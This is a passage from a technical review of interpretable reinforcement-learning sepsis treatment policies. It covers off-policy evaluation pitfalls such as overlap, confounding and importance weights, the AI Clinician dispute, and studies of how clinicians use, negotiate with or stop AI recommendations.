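| Behavioural agreement | How often two policies choose the same action in new states | That they work in the same way |
| Composition quality | How well a policy assembled from several sets of rules performs | That it settles conflicts between rules in the best way |
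| Value-model reliability | Whether estimated action values hold up on new data | That policies combined using these values will work |

Liu trained eight networks on CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing it left or right. He divided each of the four measurements, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges, which gives 256 situations. He counted a situation and an action as a rule if the network took that action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. To compare two networks, he divided the number of rules they shared by the number of distinct rules found in either. The average over all pairs was 0.56.

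He also compared the behaviour of one pair with an overlap of 0.58. The two networks had rules for 77 of the same situations, and the rules agreed in every one. Yet in 10,000 new states, the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing each network's more common action would have scored 51.3%. One network kept the pole up for the full 500 steps and the other for about 131, but a reader could not have told from the shared rules which network was better.

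The way Liu made the rules probably explains much of this. Each range is wide, so two networks can usually push the same way within it and still disagree about most of the exact states it contains. He also took the rules from the networks' actions during training, when they chose partly at random, but compared the behaviour of the finished networks. The new states came from the networks' own play, and one network may hold the pole at an angle that the other would immediately correct. In states from the weaker network's play, the stronger one pushed in the same direction 4,994 times out of 5,000.

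Forcing a network to obey the rules extracted from it did not reliably repair it either. When Liu did this during training, three of the eight networks improved and five got worse, and the average number of steps they lasted fell from 327 to 272. One network trained this way lasted 486 steps when it acted alone, but only 96 when the rules overrode it.

This single-author study used two toy tasks, with eight networks for each, and compared the behaviour of only one pair. In the other task, swinging a two-part pendulum upwards, the average rule overlap was just 0.10. The study shows that networks with similar rules can behave differently, but not how often this happens. A hospital that retrains a policy should therefore run the old and new versions on the same set of patients, including rare and severe cases, and ask doctors to review every patient whose recommended dose has changed.

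## Estimating from records whether a policy is good

A rule such as "if blood pressure is low and lactate is raised, give fluid" is simple, but following it could still lead to deaths. Until a hospital tries the rule, the main evidence about its effects comes from the records of patients whose doctors used their own judgment.

### How importance sampling works

Researchers often estimate a new policy's value by *importance sampling*. This method gives more weight to patients who received what the new policy would have recommended, so that the weighted records resemble those of a hospital that follows the new policy. Suppose that in a certain situation doctors give noradrenaline to one patient in four and fluid to the others, while the new policy always gives noradrenaline. Each patient who received noradrenaline then gets a weight of four, and the others get a weight of zero.

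When a stay involves several decisions, the method multiplies the ratios for all of them. Gottesman and colleagues give the weight of patient *n* as

$$w_n=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where the top of the fraction is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment that the patient received at step *t*, and the bottom is the doctors' probability of choosing it. Researchers multiply each patient's outcome by this weight and average the results. With enough records and correct probabilities, the estimate is right on average.

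Few studies have enough records. If a policy always recommends the same dose in the same state, a single disagreement with the doctors reduces a patient's weight to zero. The longest sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used had 20 steps. A policy that agrees with doctors on 80% of steps would match all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The AI Clinician's test set held about 3,400 patients, so at that rate about 40 of them would have any weight, each with a weight of about 87. One more death among those 40 would lower the estimated survival rate by about 2.5 percentage points. If the policy agreed with doctors on half the steps, about one 20-step record in a million would match.

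*State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) proposes leaving out the ratios for states that don't affect the outcome. If 10 of the 20 steps made no difference, about 11% of the records would match instead of 1.2%. But researchers would have to identify those steps from the same records.

A more common remedy is *weighted* importance sampling, which divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimates steadier but somewhat biased. Without it, Gottesman and colleagues got sepsis estimates that spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible −100 to 100. They then compared a learned policy with the doctors' treatment, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy appeared to do best when they combined the weights with a model of how patients respond, but it had no advantage when they used the weights alone.

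The model greatly overestimated the learned policy's value. Its estimate of about 70 would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care within a day on average.

### Why never treating sepsis can score well

In an invented group of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 are mildly ill and 400 severely ill. Doctors give neither fluid nor vasopressors to half of the mild cases and treat all of the severe ones. Survival is 95% among the mild cases, with or without treatment, and 60% among the severe ones, so 81% survive overall. To evaluate a policy of never treating patients, weighted importance sampling can use only the 300 untreated patients, all mildly ill, of whom 95% survived. The policy therefore appears to save 14 more patients in every 100, although most of the severely ill patients might die without treatment.

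The estimate fails because the records lack *overlap*. Overlap means that, for every kind of patient, any treatment the new policy might choose has some chance of appearing in the records. Here doctors never left a severely ill patient untreated, so nobody can learn from the records what would happen if they did. Dividing by the total weight in effect gives the 400 missing patients the survival rate of the 300 healthy ones.

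The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, and because the 300 patients all have the same weight, it comes to the full 300. A low figure is still a useful warning, as it was for the random policy that Matsson, Litman and Johansson tested in 2025.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In most of the AI Clinician's 500 versions, a policy of never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this result "does not pass the smell test" and cast doubt on the AI Clinician's own score.

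Their main objection was that the method evaluates doctors and the program on different patients. Some patients die despite the best care, and those deaths count against the doctors. If the program would have treated such a patient differently, the record gets almost no weight, so the death hardly counts against the program. A program could therefore score well simply by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

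Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the estimate for never treating uses only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. They argued that if it did, it would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that the doctors' treatment is closer to no treatment than the AI Clinician's is, yet scores lowest of the three.

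This reply shows that the AI Clinician did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but it doesn't show which patients the program's score depends on. Komorowski and colleagues also wrote that little can be inferred where the program and the doctors disagree, whichever of them is right. That is a serious limitation, because the program can improve on doctors' decisions only where it disagrees with them.

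Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. The best policy's score corresponded to a death rate of about 30%, but that policy recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours when mean arterial pressure was below 65.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one chosen example proves nothing. They pointed out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, probably for a reason missing from the data. They also thought it was a mistake to leave out untreated patients, since when to start a drug is one of the hardest decisions in medicine. They are right that the example can't show what the AI Clinician would have done, but it does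 show that a policy can score well by this kind of estimate while giving advice that looks dangerous.

Jeter and colleagues also criticized the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average for that step may then look normal, and Jeter and colleagues warned that the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is coarse and called it a first compromise between the available data and the need to capture rapid changes.

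When Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the model fitted the data, the developers reported simulating 2.5 million patients. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. The fit is close, but the simulated patients received the treatments that doctors usually gave, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model correctly predicts the effects of other doses.

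### What doctors knew and the state leaves out

Even with good overlap, *confounding* can make an estimate wrong. Confounding happens when the analysis leaves out something that affects both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. A short list of concepts can create confounding by omitting such a fact, even if the fact is in the records.

In this invented example, 200 patients all have low blood pressure and raised lactate. Half of them also have fluid on the lungs. Their doctors know this and usually avoid giving those patients more fluid.

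| Lungs | Received fluid | Survival with fluid | Received noradrenaline | Survival with noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 85% | 10 | 80% |
| Fluid on the lungs | 10 | 70% | 90 | 80% |

If the concept list omits the lungs, all 200 patients have the same concept values. Survival was 83.5% among those who received fluid and 80% among those who received noradrenaline, so a policy of always giving fluid looks better. But doctors had mostly given fluid to the patients who could tolerate it, and if all 200 received it, only 77.5% would survive.

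Adding "fluid on the lungs" to the list corrects the estimate to 77.5%. The ten patients who received fluid despite having fluid on their lungs now count ten times each, and the 90 with clear lungs count about 1.1 times each. Half of the estimate therefore depends on ten people, and the effective sample size falls from 100 to 36. A shorter list makes an estimate steadier but more likely to be biased.

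Developers can't solve this by adding every recorded fact to the state, because the weights would become too uneven. They also have to decide how to summarise a patient's history. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether predicting the response to a vasopressor requires the last dose, the total dose so far or the time of every dose. If doctors considered the total and the state contains only the last dose, the total can confound the estimate. Information that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks sicker than expected from the measurements, can confound it however many recorded facts the state includes.

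### Comparing patients with prototypes

Hospital records don't contain the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment, which are the denominators in the weights, so researchers usually train a model to predict what doctors would do. If that model is a neural network, a doctor can't easily see where its predictions are wrong. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) instead compares each patient with ten *prototypes*, real patients whom an algorithm selects as typical.

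A neural network converts each patient's history up to that point into a list of numbers, and a formula like the one Zhang and colleagues used for decision regions measures how similar two lists are. The two prototypes most similar to the patient then determine the probability of each treatment. A doctor can read the prototypes' charts but cannot see why the network's output makes two patients similar.

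Matsson and Johansson rebuilt the AI Clinician with its developers' code. Both it and a policy of never giving drugs appeared to do better than the doctors, and the no-drug policy seemed to do especially well. The prototypes helped explain these scores.

| Prototype | Typical patient | Problem with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Probably severely ill, with aggressive treatment | Doctors rarely withheld all drugs, so the estimate for never treating ignores most of these patients |
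| 7 | Fairly healthy, usually untreated | The AI Clinician recommends fluid, which doctors rarely gave, so a few records get large weights |
| 6 and 9 | Less ill than prototype 3 at the start of the stay, in the case of 9 | The AI Clinician recommends moderate fluid with a low vasopressor dose, which doctors never gave, so its score doesn't reflect this advice |

These results support part of Jeter and colleagues' criticism. The AI Clinician's developers had excluded decisions that were rare within each cluster, but a treatment can be fairly common in a cluster and still be absent among the patients who most resemble a particular prototype.

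The prototypes make the predictions slightly less accurate. The model with ten prototypes predicted 57% of doctors' choices correctly, compared with 62% for a similar network without prototypes. Small errors in the predicted probabilities compound because the method multiplies these probabilities over many steps.

Matsson and Johansson measured the effect in a sepsis simulator, where they knew each policy's true value. On a scale from −1, where everyone dies, to 1, where everyone survives, estimates for stays of 15 steps were wrong by an average of 0.46 with a simple prototype model and 0.40 with an ordinary network, or 23 and 20 percentage points of survival. The prototype model's error was only slightly larger, and both were too large for choosing a treatment. The majority policies in the 2025 study with Litman avoid much of this problem, at least for arthritis, because they recommend treatments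 that doctors already use often.

### Asking a doctor to check the influential records

Sometimes an estimate depends heavily on a few records, and a doctor may notice that something is wrong with them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, calculated how much an estimate would change without a particular step of a patient's stay:

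$$\tilde I_j=\frac{\lvert\hat v_{-j}-\hat v\rvert}{\lvert\hat v\rvert}$$

Here *v̂* is the policy's estimated value and *v̂*₋ⱼ is the estimate without step *j*. The researchers flagged any step whose removal changed the estimate by more than 5%.

They tested this on 346 patients with dangerously low blood pressure, whose records contained 6,863 steps. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar patient states. They estimated its value with fitted Q-evaluation, which works out the value of a treatment from similar patients who received it. Six steps exceeded the limit, few enough for an intensive care doctor to review each one.

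One flagged step changed the estimate by 29%. The patient's blood pressure appeared to have dropped sharply, yet nobody had treated it. The patient was alert, was passing a normal amount of urine and had stable pressure before and after, so the doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. After the team replaced it with the last normal value, the step had little influence on the estimate. In another flagged step, a patient deteriorated suddenly but treatment appeared only in the following step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp, and correcting it solved the problem. The doctor could spot both problems because the state consisted of familiar measurements instead of cluster numbers.

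The team also tested the method in a chemotherapy simulator, where they could calculate the true value. When the method flagged nothing, the estimate was wrong by less than 1%. In another case, the flagged steps led to a point where no similar patient had received the recommended treatment, and the estimate was wrong by 38%. Software can detect such a dead end without a doctor's help. A doctor is more useful when the flagged patients do have matches but responded unusually to treatment. This happened in a third case, where the estimate was wrong by 23%.

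The method is much worse at catching errors that affect many records. Removing any one of the 300 untreated patients in the sepsis example would barely change the estimate, so the software would flag none of them. It would probably also miss the confounding in the example about fluid on the lungs. So a doctor who finds nothing wrong with the flagged records has only limited grounds for trusting the estimate.

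### Putting concepts into the weights

Majumdar, Teversham and Parbhoo (2024), in *Concept-Driven Off Policy Evaluation*, use concepts to calculate the weights themselves. Their estimator replaces the full state with the concept values *c*:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_{n,t},\qquad \rho_n=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi_e^c(a_{n,t}\mid c_{n,t})}{\pi_b^c(a_{n,t}\mid c_{n,t})}$$

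Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. A second version weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. Both versions treat patients with the same concept values as alike, which tends to make the weights more even. In the example about fluid on the lungs, leaving out the fluid concept reduced the largest weight from 10 to 2.

Majumdar and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased if people define the concepts in advance and an assumption called completeness holds. They explain completeness as every action having some chance of appearing in the data, but their formula reverses this and requires the new policy to have some chance of choosing every action that doctors chose. A fixed policy almost never meets that condition.

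The proof also averages over the records as if doctors had chosen treatments from the concept values alone. If doctors also consider the patient's lungs, this assumption fails, and the estimator would give 83.5% in the example instead of the true 77.5%. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address hidden confounding or leakage.

They also prove that concepts lower the variance, which is how much the estimate would change with a different sample of patients. The proof assumes that the covariance between the weighted rewards at any two steps is no higher when using concepts than when using full states. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Since the variance of a sum is the total of these covariances, the proof comes close to assuming its result.

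The team proves that when a computer learns the concepts from data, the estimates are biased in general, unless doctors' probabilities of choosing each action are the same given the concepts as given the full state. The team therefore also assumes that the two sets of probabilities differ by at most β, which the user chooses.

The researchers first tested the method in a grid world, where a program tries to reach a target despite wind. They defined 25 concept values from the wind and the distance to the target. The average squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than with the usual estimators, because the variance was much lower. The bias was slightly higher, even though the theory predicts none.

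Their hospital test used MIMIC-III patients with low blood pressure and a policy that gave 10% more vasopressor than doctors did. Using concepts reduced the variance of the estimate about tenfold, but an estimate can have low variance and still be wrong. The researchers could not check its accuracy because nobody knows the policy's true value.

The hospital concepts were also an odd choice. They were 15 measurements, each divided into ten levels, which makes a quadrillion combinations. They included magnesium and chloride but not blood pressure or earlier doses, both of which doctors consider when deciding on vasopressors. The paper interprets a very low creatinine level in one set of values as kidney injury, but kidney injury raises creatinine. Even when concepts have names, someone who knows the medicine has to check how people interpret them.

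In a further test, the computer learned four concepts, each a weighted sum of readable measurements. One goal of the training was to reduce the variance. In the hospital data, this lowered the variance by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with the usual estimators. In the grid world, it also increased the bias. Choosing concepts this way is risky because ignoring a difference between patients can lower the variance even when the difference matters for treatment.

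### Correcting concepts to improve an estimate

Majumdar and colleagues also changed some of the learned concepts and recalculated the estimate. These interventions affect only the evaluation, unlike a doctor's correction, which changes the advice for a patient. In the grid world, replacing wrong concepts with the true ones reduced the bias and the overall error. Replacing them with the full state worked less well.

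For the hospital patients, the team replaced the concepts whenever urine output was 30 mL an hour or less, because the estimates varied most for these patients. Going back to the full state increased the variance. Using concepts that the computer had learned for the second version of the estimator reduced it by another factor of 10 to 100. But no doctor supplied these concepts, and the team again couldn't measure the bias. The hospital test therefore shows only that different concepts can reduce the variance, not that they can improve the estimate as correct concepts did in the grid world.

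An auditor could test for confounding by adding one plausible missing concept at a time, such as fluid on the lungs, and repeating the estimate. If the policy's advantage disappears, confounding may have produced it. If the advantage remains but the effective sample size falls sharply, the records contain too little relevant data to show whether the advantage is real.

### What only a trial can settle

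No analysis of past records can rule out that doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning which patients' doctors receive the policy's advice, so unrecorded differences between the two groups tend to balance out. A trial can also include advice that doctors rarely follow today, if a person checks it first. It also measures what happens when doctors accept some recommendations and reject others.

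Before a trial, a hospital could run the policy on current patients without showing its advice to anyone. The hospital would learn whether the software can compute the concepts from live data and how often its advice differs from the doctors' decisions, but not whether patients would do better under the policy, because they would still receive their usual care.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing before clinical use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 17%, a randomised trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group, more than five times as many as Peake and colleagues had in their trial of early vasopressors. No hospital could test all 500 versions of the AI Clinician this way, so researchers will still need estimates from records to decide which policy is worth a trial.

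## What doctors do with explained recommendations

A trial of a treatment policy also tests the doctors who use it, since they decide which recommendations to follow. Researchers have studied these decisions in cheaper experiments, in which doctors see a program's advice and decide how to treat past or invented patients. Most of the programs explained their advice by ranking the measurements behind it, or in a similar way. Very few used concepts, so the results are only indirect evidence about concept policies.

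### Advice changes doses with or without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis, presented on a computer. The doctors saw only the medical data for some patients, and for others they also saw other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's advice, or that advice with a ranking of the measurements behind it. The table shows how far, on average, their doses were from those chosen by doctors who saw only the medical data for the same patients.

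| Extra information | Difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Over four hours, 90 mL an hour adds up to 360 mL. But the measure counts differences in either direction, so part of each figure reflects how much doctors disagree about doses even without advice. Seeing other doctors' doses did not have a statistically significant effect. The AI advice had a significant effect, and the explanation did not increase it.

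A useful explanation would make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these two effects could cancel out in an average. The experiment could not separate them because nobody knows the right doses for these patients. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not make physiological sense.

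*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with 24 intensive care clinicians, who thought aloud while treating four patients from hospital records. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and picked moments when it disagreed with what doctors had most often done. Each clinician treated the first patient without advice, the second with advice alone, the third with a chart of the measurements that had placed the patient in a cluster, and the fourth with a chart comparing five treatments.

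About 42% of the clinicians' decisions fully matched the advice, whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen it. They rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements, and said it helped their confidence more. However, everyone saw the versions in the same order, so they may have given higher ratings because they were getting used to the program.

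The chart also did not show how the program got from the patient's cluster to the treatment, only why she belonged to that cluster. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, would be a reason to give fluid rather than a vasopressor, and rejected the advice.

### Following part of the advice

Half of the 24 clinicians studied by Sivaraman and colleagues "negotiated", doing something between accepting and rejecting the advice, although the researchers had expected them to do one or the other. For example, one gave the recommended fluid but wanted to wait a couple of hours before adding the vasopressor, in case the fluid was enough. In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, these twelve clinicians followed it for one drug but not the other. Of the other twelve, seven ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected it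 as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it.

This is a reasonable way to treat a patient, but it makes the estimates from records less relevant. Those estimates assume the patient gets both recommended doses at every step. If doctors routinely follow half of each recommendation, their patients receive a mixture that nobody has evaluated. The result could be better or worse than either the policy or usual care.

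Some of the disagreement came from how the AI Clinician defines its actions, and no explanation would have resolved it. One of its fluid levels is about 75 mL over four hours, and one clinician said, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Others were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours because they would normally check the patient's response after an hour or two.

### Stopping unsafe advice

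In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice dangerous advice presented as coming from an AI program. They simulated an intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients, for 228 trials in total. The researchers invented all the advice and its explanations but told the doctors that the program had done well on past records. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was to increase vasopressors sharply for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

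The doctors examined the patient and chose their own doses before they saw the advice. They then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts trials in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% excludes these requests, which doctors made in 36% of the trials with safe advice, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

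Doctors would probably catch fewer mistakes in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the stopping rate. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem.

How often doctors stop safe advice also matters. If 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped safe and unsafe ones at the rates in this experiment, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Many patients would miss out on a benefit if the program's safe advice is better than usual care. If it is no better, the program would interrupt doctors without improving care.

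Unsafe advice could also influence doctors who refused to let a machine carry it out. After seeing it, they changed their own vasopressor dose by 0.08 µg per kilogram per minute on average, nearly as much as the entire dose that the woman with pneumonia is receiving. They had more room to change because the unsafe doses were so far from their own, but the share of the gap they closed did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors who changed their dose most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would give a hospital another chance to catch the error.

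Each doctor had two unsafe trials, and in one of them the nurse also tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, agreed to let the unsafe treatment go ahead.

### Whether explanations help to catch errors

Every recommendation in the simulated room appeared on the same screen as four explanations: the advantage of the recommended dose over the alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three past cases that had influenced the program most. Because no doctor saw the advice without the explanations, the experiment can't show whether they helped anyone reject it.

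*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about whether doctors looked at the explanations. It analysed the same experiment using data from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had worked, and counted fixations, which are moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The whole screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Each explanation received an average of 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The difference for the explanations was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculate that 19 doctors were too few to detect one, so doctors may still have looked at the explanations a little more when the advice was unsafe.

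Festor and colleagues also report that doctors did not look back at the monitor or the patient's chart more often after unsafe advice. They had just examined the patient and may have remembered what they needed. But a doctor who wants to check a concept such as "already on a high vasopressor dose" may have to look again.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) compared different explanations directly. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (a best choice), 0.5 (a fair choice) or 0 (a worst choice). The researchers invented the program's advice and made a third of it wrong. The table gives the clinicians' average scores.

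| What clinicians saw | Score when the advice was right | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without an explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four relevant facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and significantly lower when they received wrong advice with four facts from the patient's history. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter responding to the study, McCradden (2021) concludes that explanations may not live up to people's ethical hopes for them. The study shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice. But it doesn't show that the facts did harm, because the differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant.

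The prescribing rules included a preference for sedating drugs when a patient can't sleep. Of the explanations tested, these rules are the most like a readable policy, and clinicians who saw them with wrong advice had the highest score in that column. That result could easily be chance, so it is a reason to test such rules again, not evidence that they work.

The clinicians in this study also made little use of good advice. The program would have scored 0.667 by itself, but clinicians who saw its advice scored 0.356 overall, almost the same as without it.

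*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) describes a British experiment in which 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals decided whether 12 invented patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The clinicians could identify and ignore an AI program's incorrect advice, mostly without its explanations, which they used only 9% of the time when available. The program had no effect on many decisions, and where it did, it made clinicians more cautious about switching.

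The doctors in the simulated room may have resisted wrong advice better than the psychiatrists because they had to choose a dose before seeing the advice, while the psychiatrists saw it together with the patient's description. The errors in the advice also differed, and an extreme dose of vasopressor is easier to recognise than a poor choice among 24 antidepressants. A hospital could cheaply have doctors decide first by hiding the advice until they have entered a plan, though they might find this tedious.

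### Information that changes a doctor's reasoning

In a later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked at how separate pieces of information affect a doctor's thinking. They first joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complicated sepsis patients, three of them with help from a program. The program compared each patient with 100 similar past patients, and each version showed different information, such as the patient's unusual features, the risk of death, or what other doctors had done.

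Unusual features of a patient visibly influenced doctors' reasoning, but features shared with similar patients did not. For example, the program highlighted one patient's history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more evidence, decided the problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who treated her without the program gave more than a litre.

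Seeing a treatment mentioned could also change a doctor's decision. Another patient had probably received too much fluid, and 19 doctors saw a mention of diuretics, drugs that remove fluid through the urine, in the program's output. Twelve of them considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without the program considered them. Some doctors also dropped a plan after seeing that few others had chosen it, which could prevent mistakes but also discourage good decisions that are rare.

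The groups were small, and nobody knows which decisions would have been best for these patients, but the results suggest how doctors might read a list of concepts. For the woman with pneumonia, "low blood pressure: yes" would probably have no effect on a doctor who has just looked at the monitor. "Fluid on the lungs: yes" would surprise a doctor who has just seen clear lungs on an ultrasound, and who might then correct it. Software could make such surprises easier to notice by highlighting concepts that are unusual for similar patients.

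### What doctors' ratings can show

Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi*, asked doctors to rate a sepsis policy whose design is fairly close to a concept policy. Delphi, which they trained on MIMIC-III records, sorts measurements into levels such as "low" and "high" and applies written rules to them, for example "if mean arterial pressure is low and lactate is high, give a medium dose of vasopressor". Each rule's weight is the product of how well the patient fits each condition and the policy's confidence in the rule. A pressure of 55 fits "low" at 0.9 and a lactate of 3.8 fits "high" at 0.7, so with a confidence of 0.8 the rule's weight is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

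Delphi combines the rules with action values from a neural network, so each dose depends only partly on the rules. A language model writes an explanation for the doctor. The doctor can read and check the rules without knowing how much the network contributed, as with a residual connection.

Eight intensive care doctors rated treatment decisions for 50 patients on a seven-point scale. Some decisions came from Delphi and some from the patients' own doctors, and the raters were not supposed to know the source of each decision. Delphi's decisions scored 5.40 for being understandable, against 4.96 for those made by the patients' doctors, and 5.01 for safety, against 4.54. The raters would have adopted 84% of Delphi's decisions and 78% of those made by the patients' doctors.

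These results are the raters' opinions, because no patient received Delphi's treatment. The blinding may also have failed. Raters spent 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's decisions and 4.2 seconds on each of the doctors'. Tao and colleagues attribute the extra time to deeper reflection, but Delphi's decisions may have come with more text. If so, the raters could probably guess the source, and a dose with a written justification seems easier to understand than one without.

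A second comparison covered 30 decisions. Delphi with explanations scored 4.8 for being understandable and 4.0 for safety, while an ordinary reinforcement learning policy without explanations scored 4.5 and 3.8. Because the policies themselves differed, Delphi's higher scores could come from its advice, its explanations or both.

The most common reason for rejecting Delphi's advice was that it left out key factors (30%), followed by that it seemed too simple (25%). A policy that uses a short list of concepts would be open to the same objections.

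Doctors' ratings of explanations are also a poor guide to what they will do. In the experiment with 86 doctors, those who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. In the simulated room, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of ten clinicians, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found that those who said the explanations had helped them had usually become more accurate. But the researchers asked whether the explanations had helped only once the clinicians had finished, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would benefit.

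### People using prototypes and concepts

The clinicians in that study estimated the age of a fetus from each of 65 ultrasound images, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of each image with prototypes, which were similar parts of the model's training images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation could be due to chance, and the model alone had an error of only 9.4 days.

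Individual clinicians varied widely around the average. With explanations, one clinician's rate of agreement with the model's estimates rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Clinicians don't normally estimate fetal age by eye, so they may have depended on the model more than they would in their usual work.

*State2Explanation* (Das and colleagues, 2023) used concepts to explain a reinforcement learning program's moves in Connect 4 and in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. People who received these explanations improved significantly at the games. According to *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), each group had only 15 people, and they played alone before and after a session with the explanations. The study therefore shows that concepts can teach people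 to play better. This is encouraging for researchers who hope that doctors will learn from a treatment policy, but the players could not correct a concept.

Some doctors corrected a model's concepts in a study of skin disease. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) showed 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology ten photographs each. The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and whether the condition was malignant. It was right for 70% of these images. Seven of the doctors used sliders to change concept values. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. The researchers classified 48 changes as clear corrections and the other 45 as cases where the doctor was unsure or was testing how the model would respond.

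Furby and colleagues also gave a concept model to 104 people playing blackjack. Across the two studies, concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not make them significantly more accurate. People sometimes misplaced their trust in the model. Bogani and colleagues point out that all the dermatologists had concepts they could change, so they could not be compared with doctors who had only the diagnosis or no help.

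### A larger test of correcting concepts

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 people from the general public. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts in each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about 80% of them. They randomly assigned participants to receive different amounts of help.

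| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

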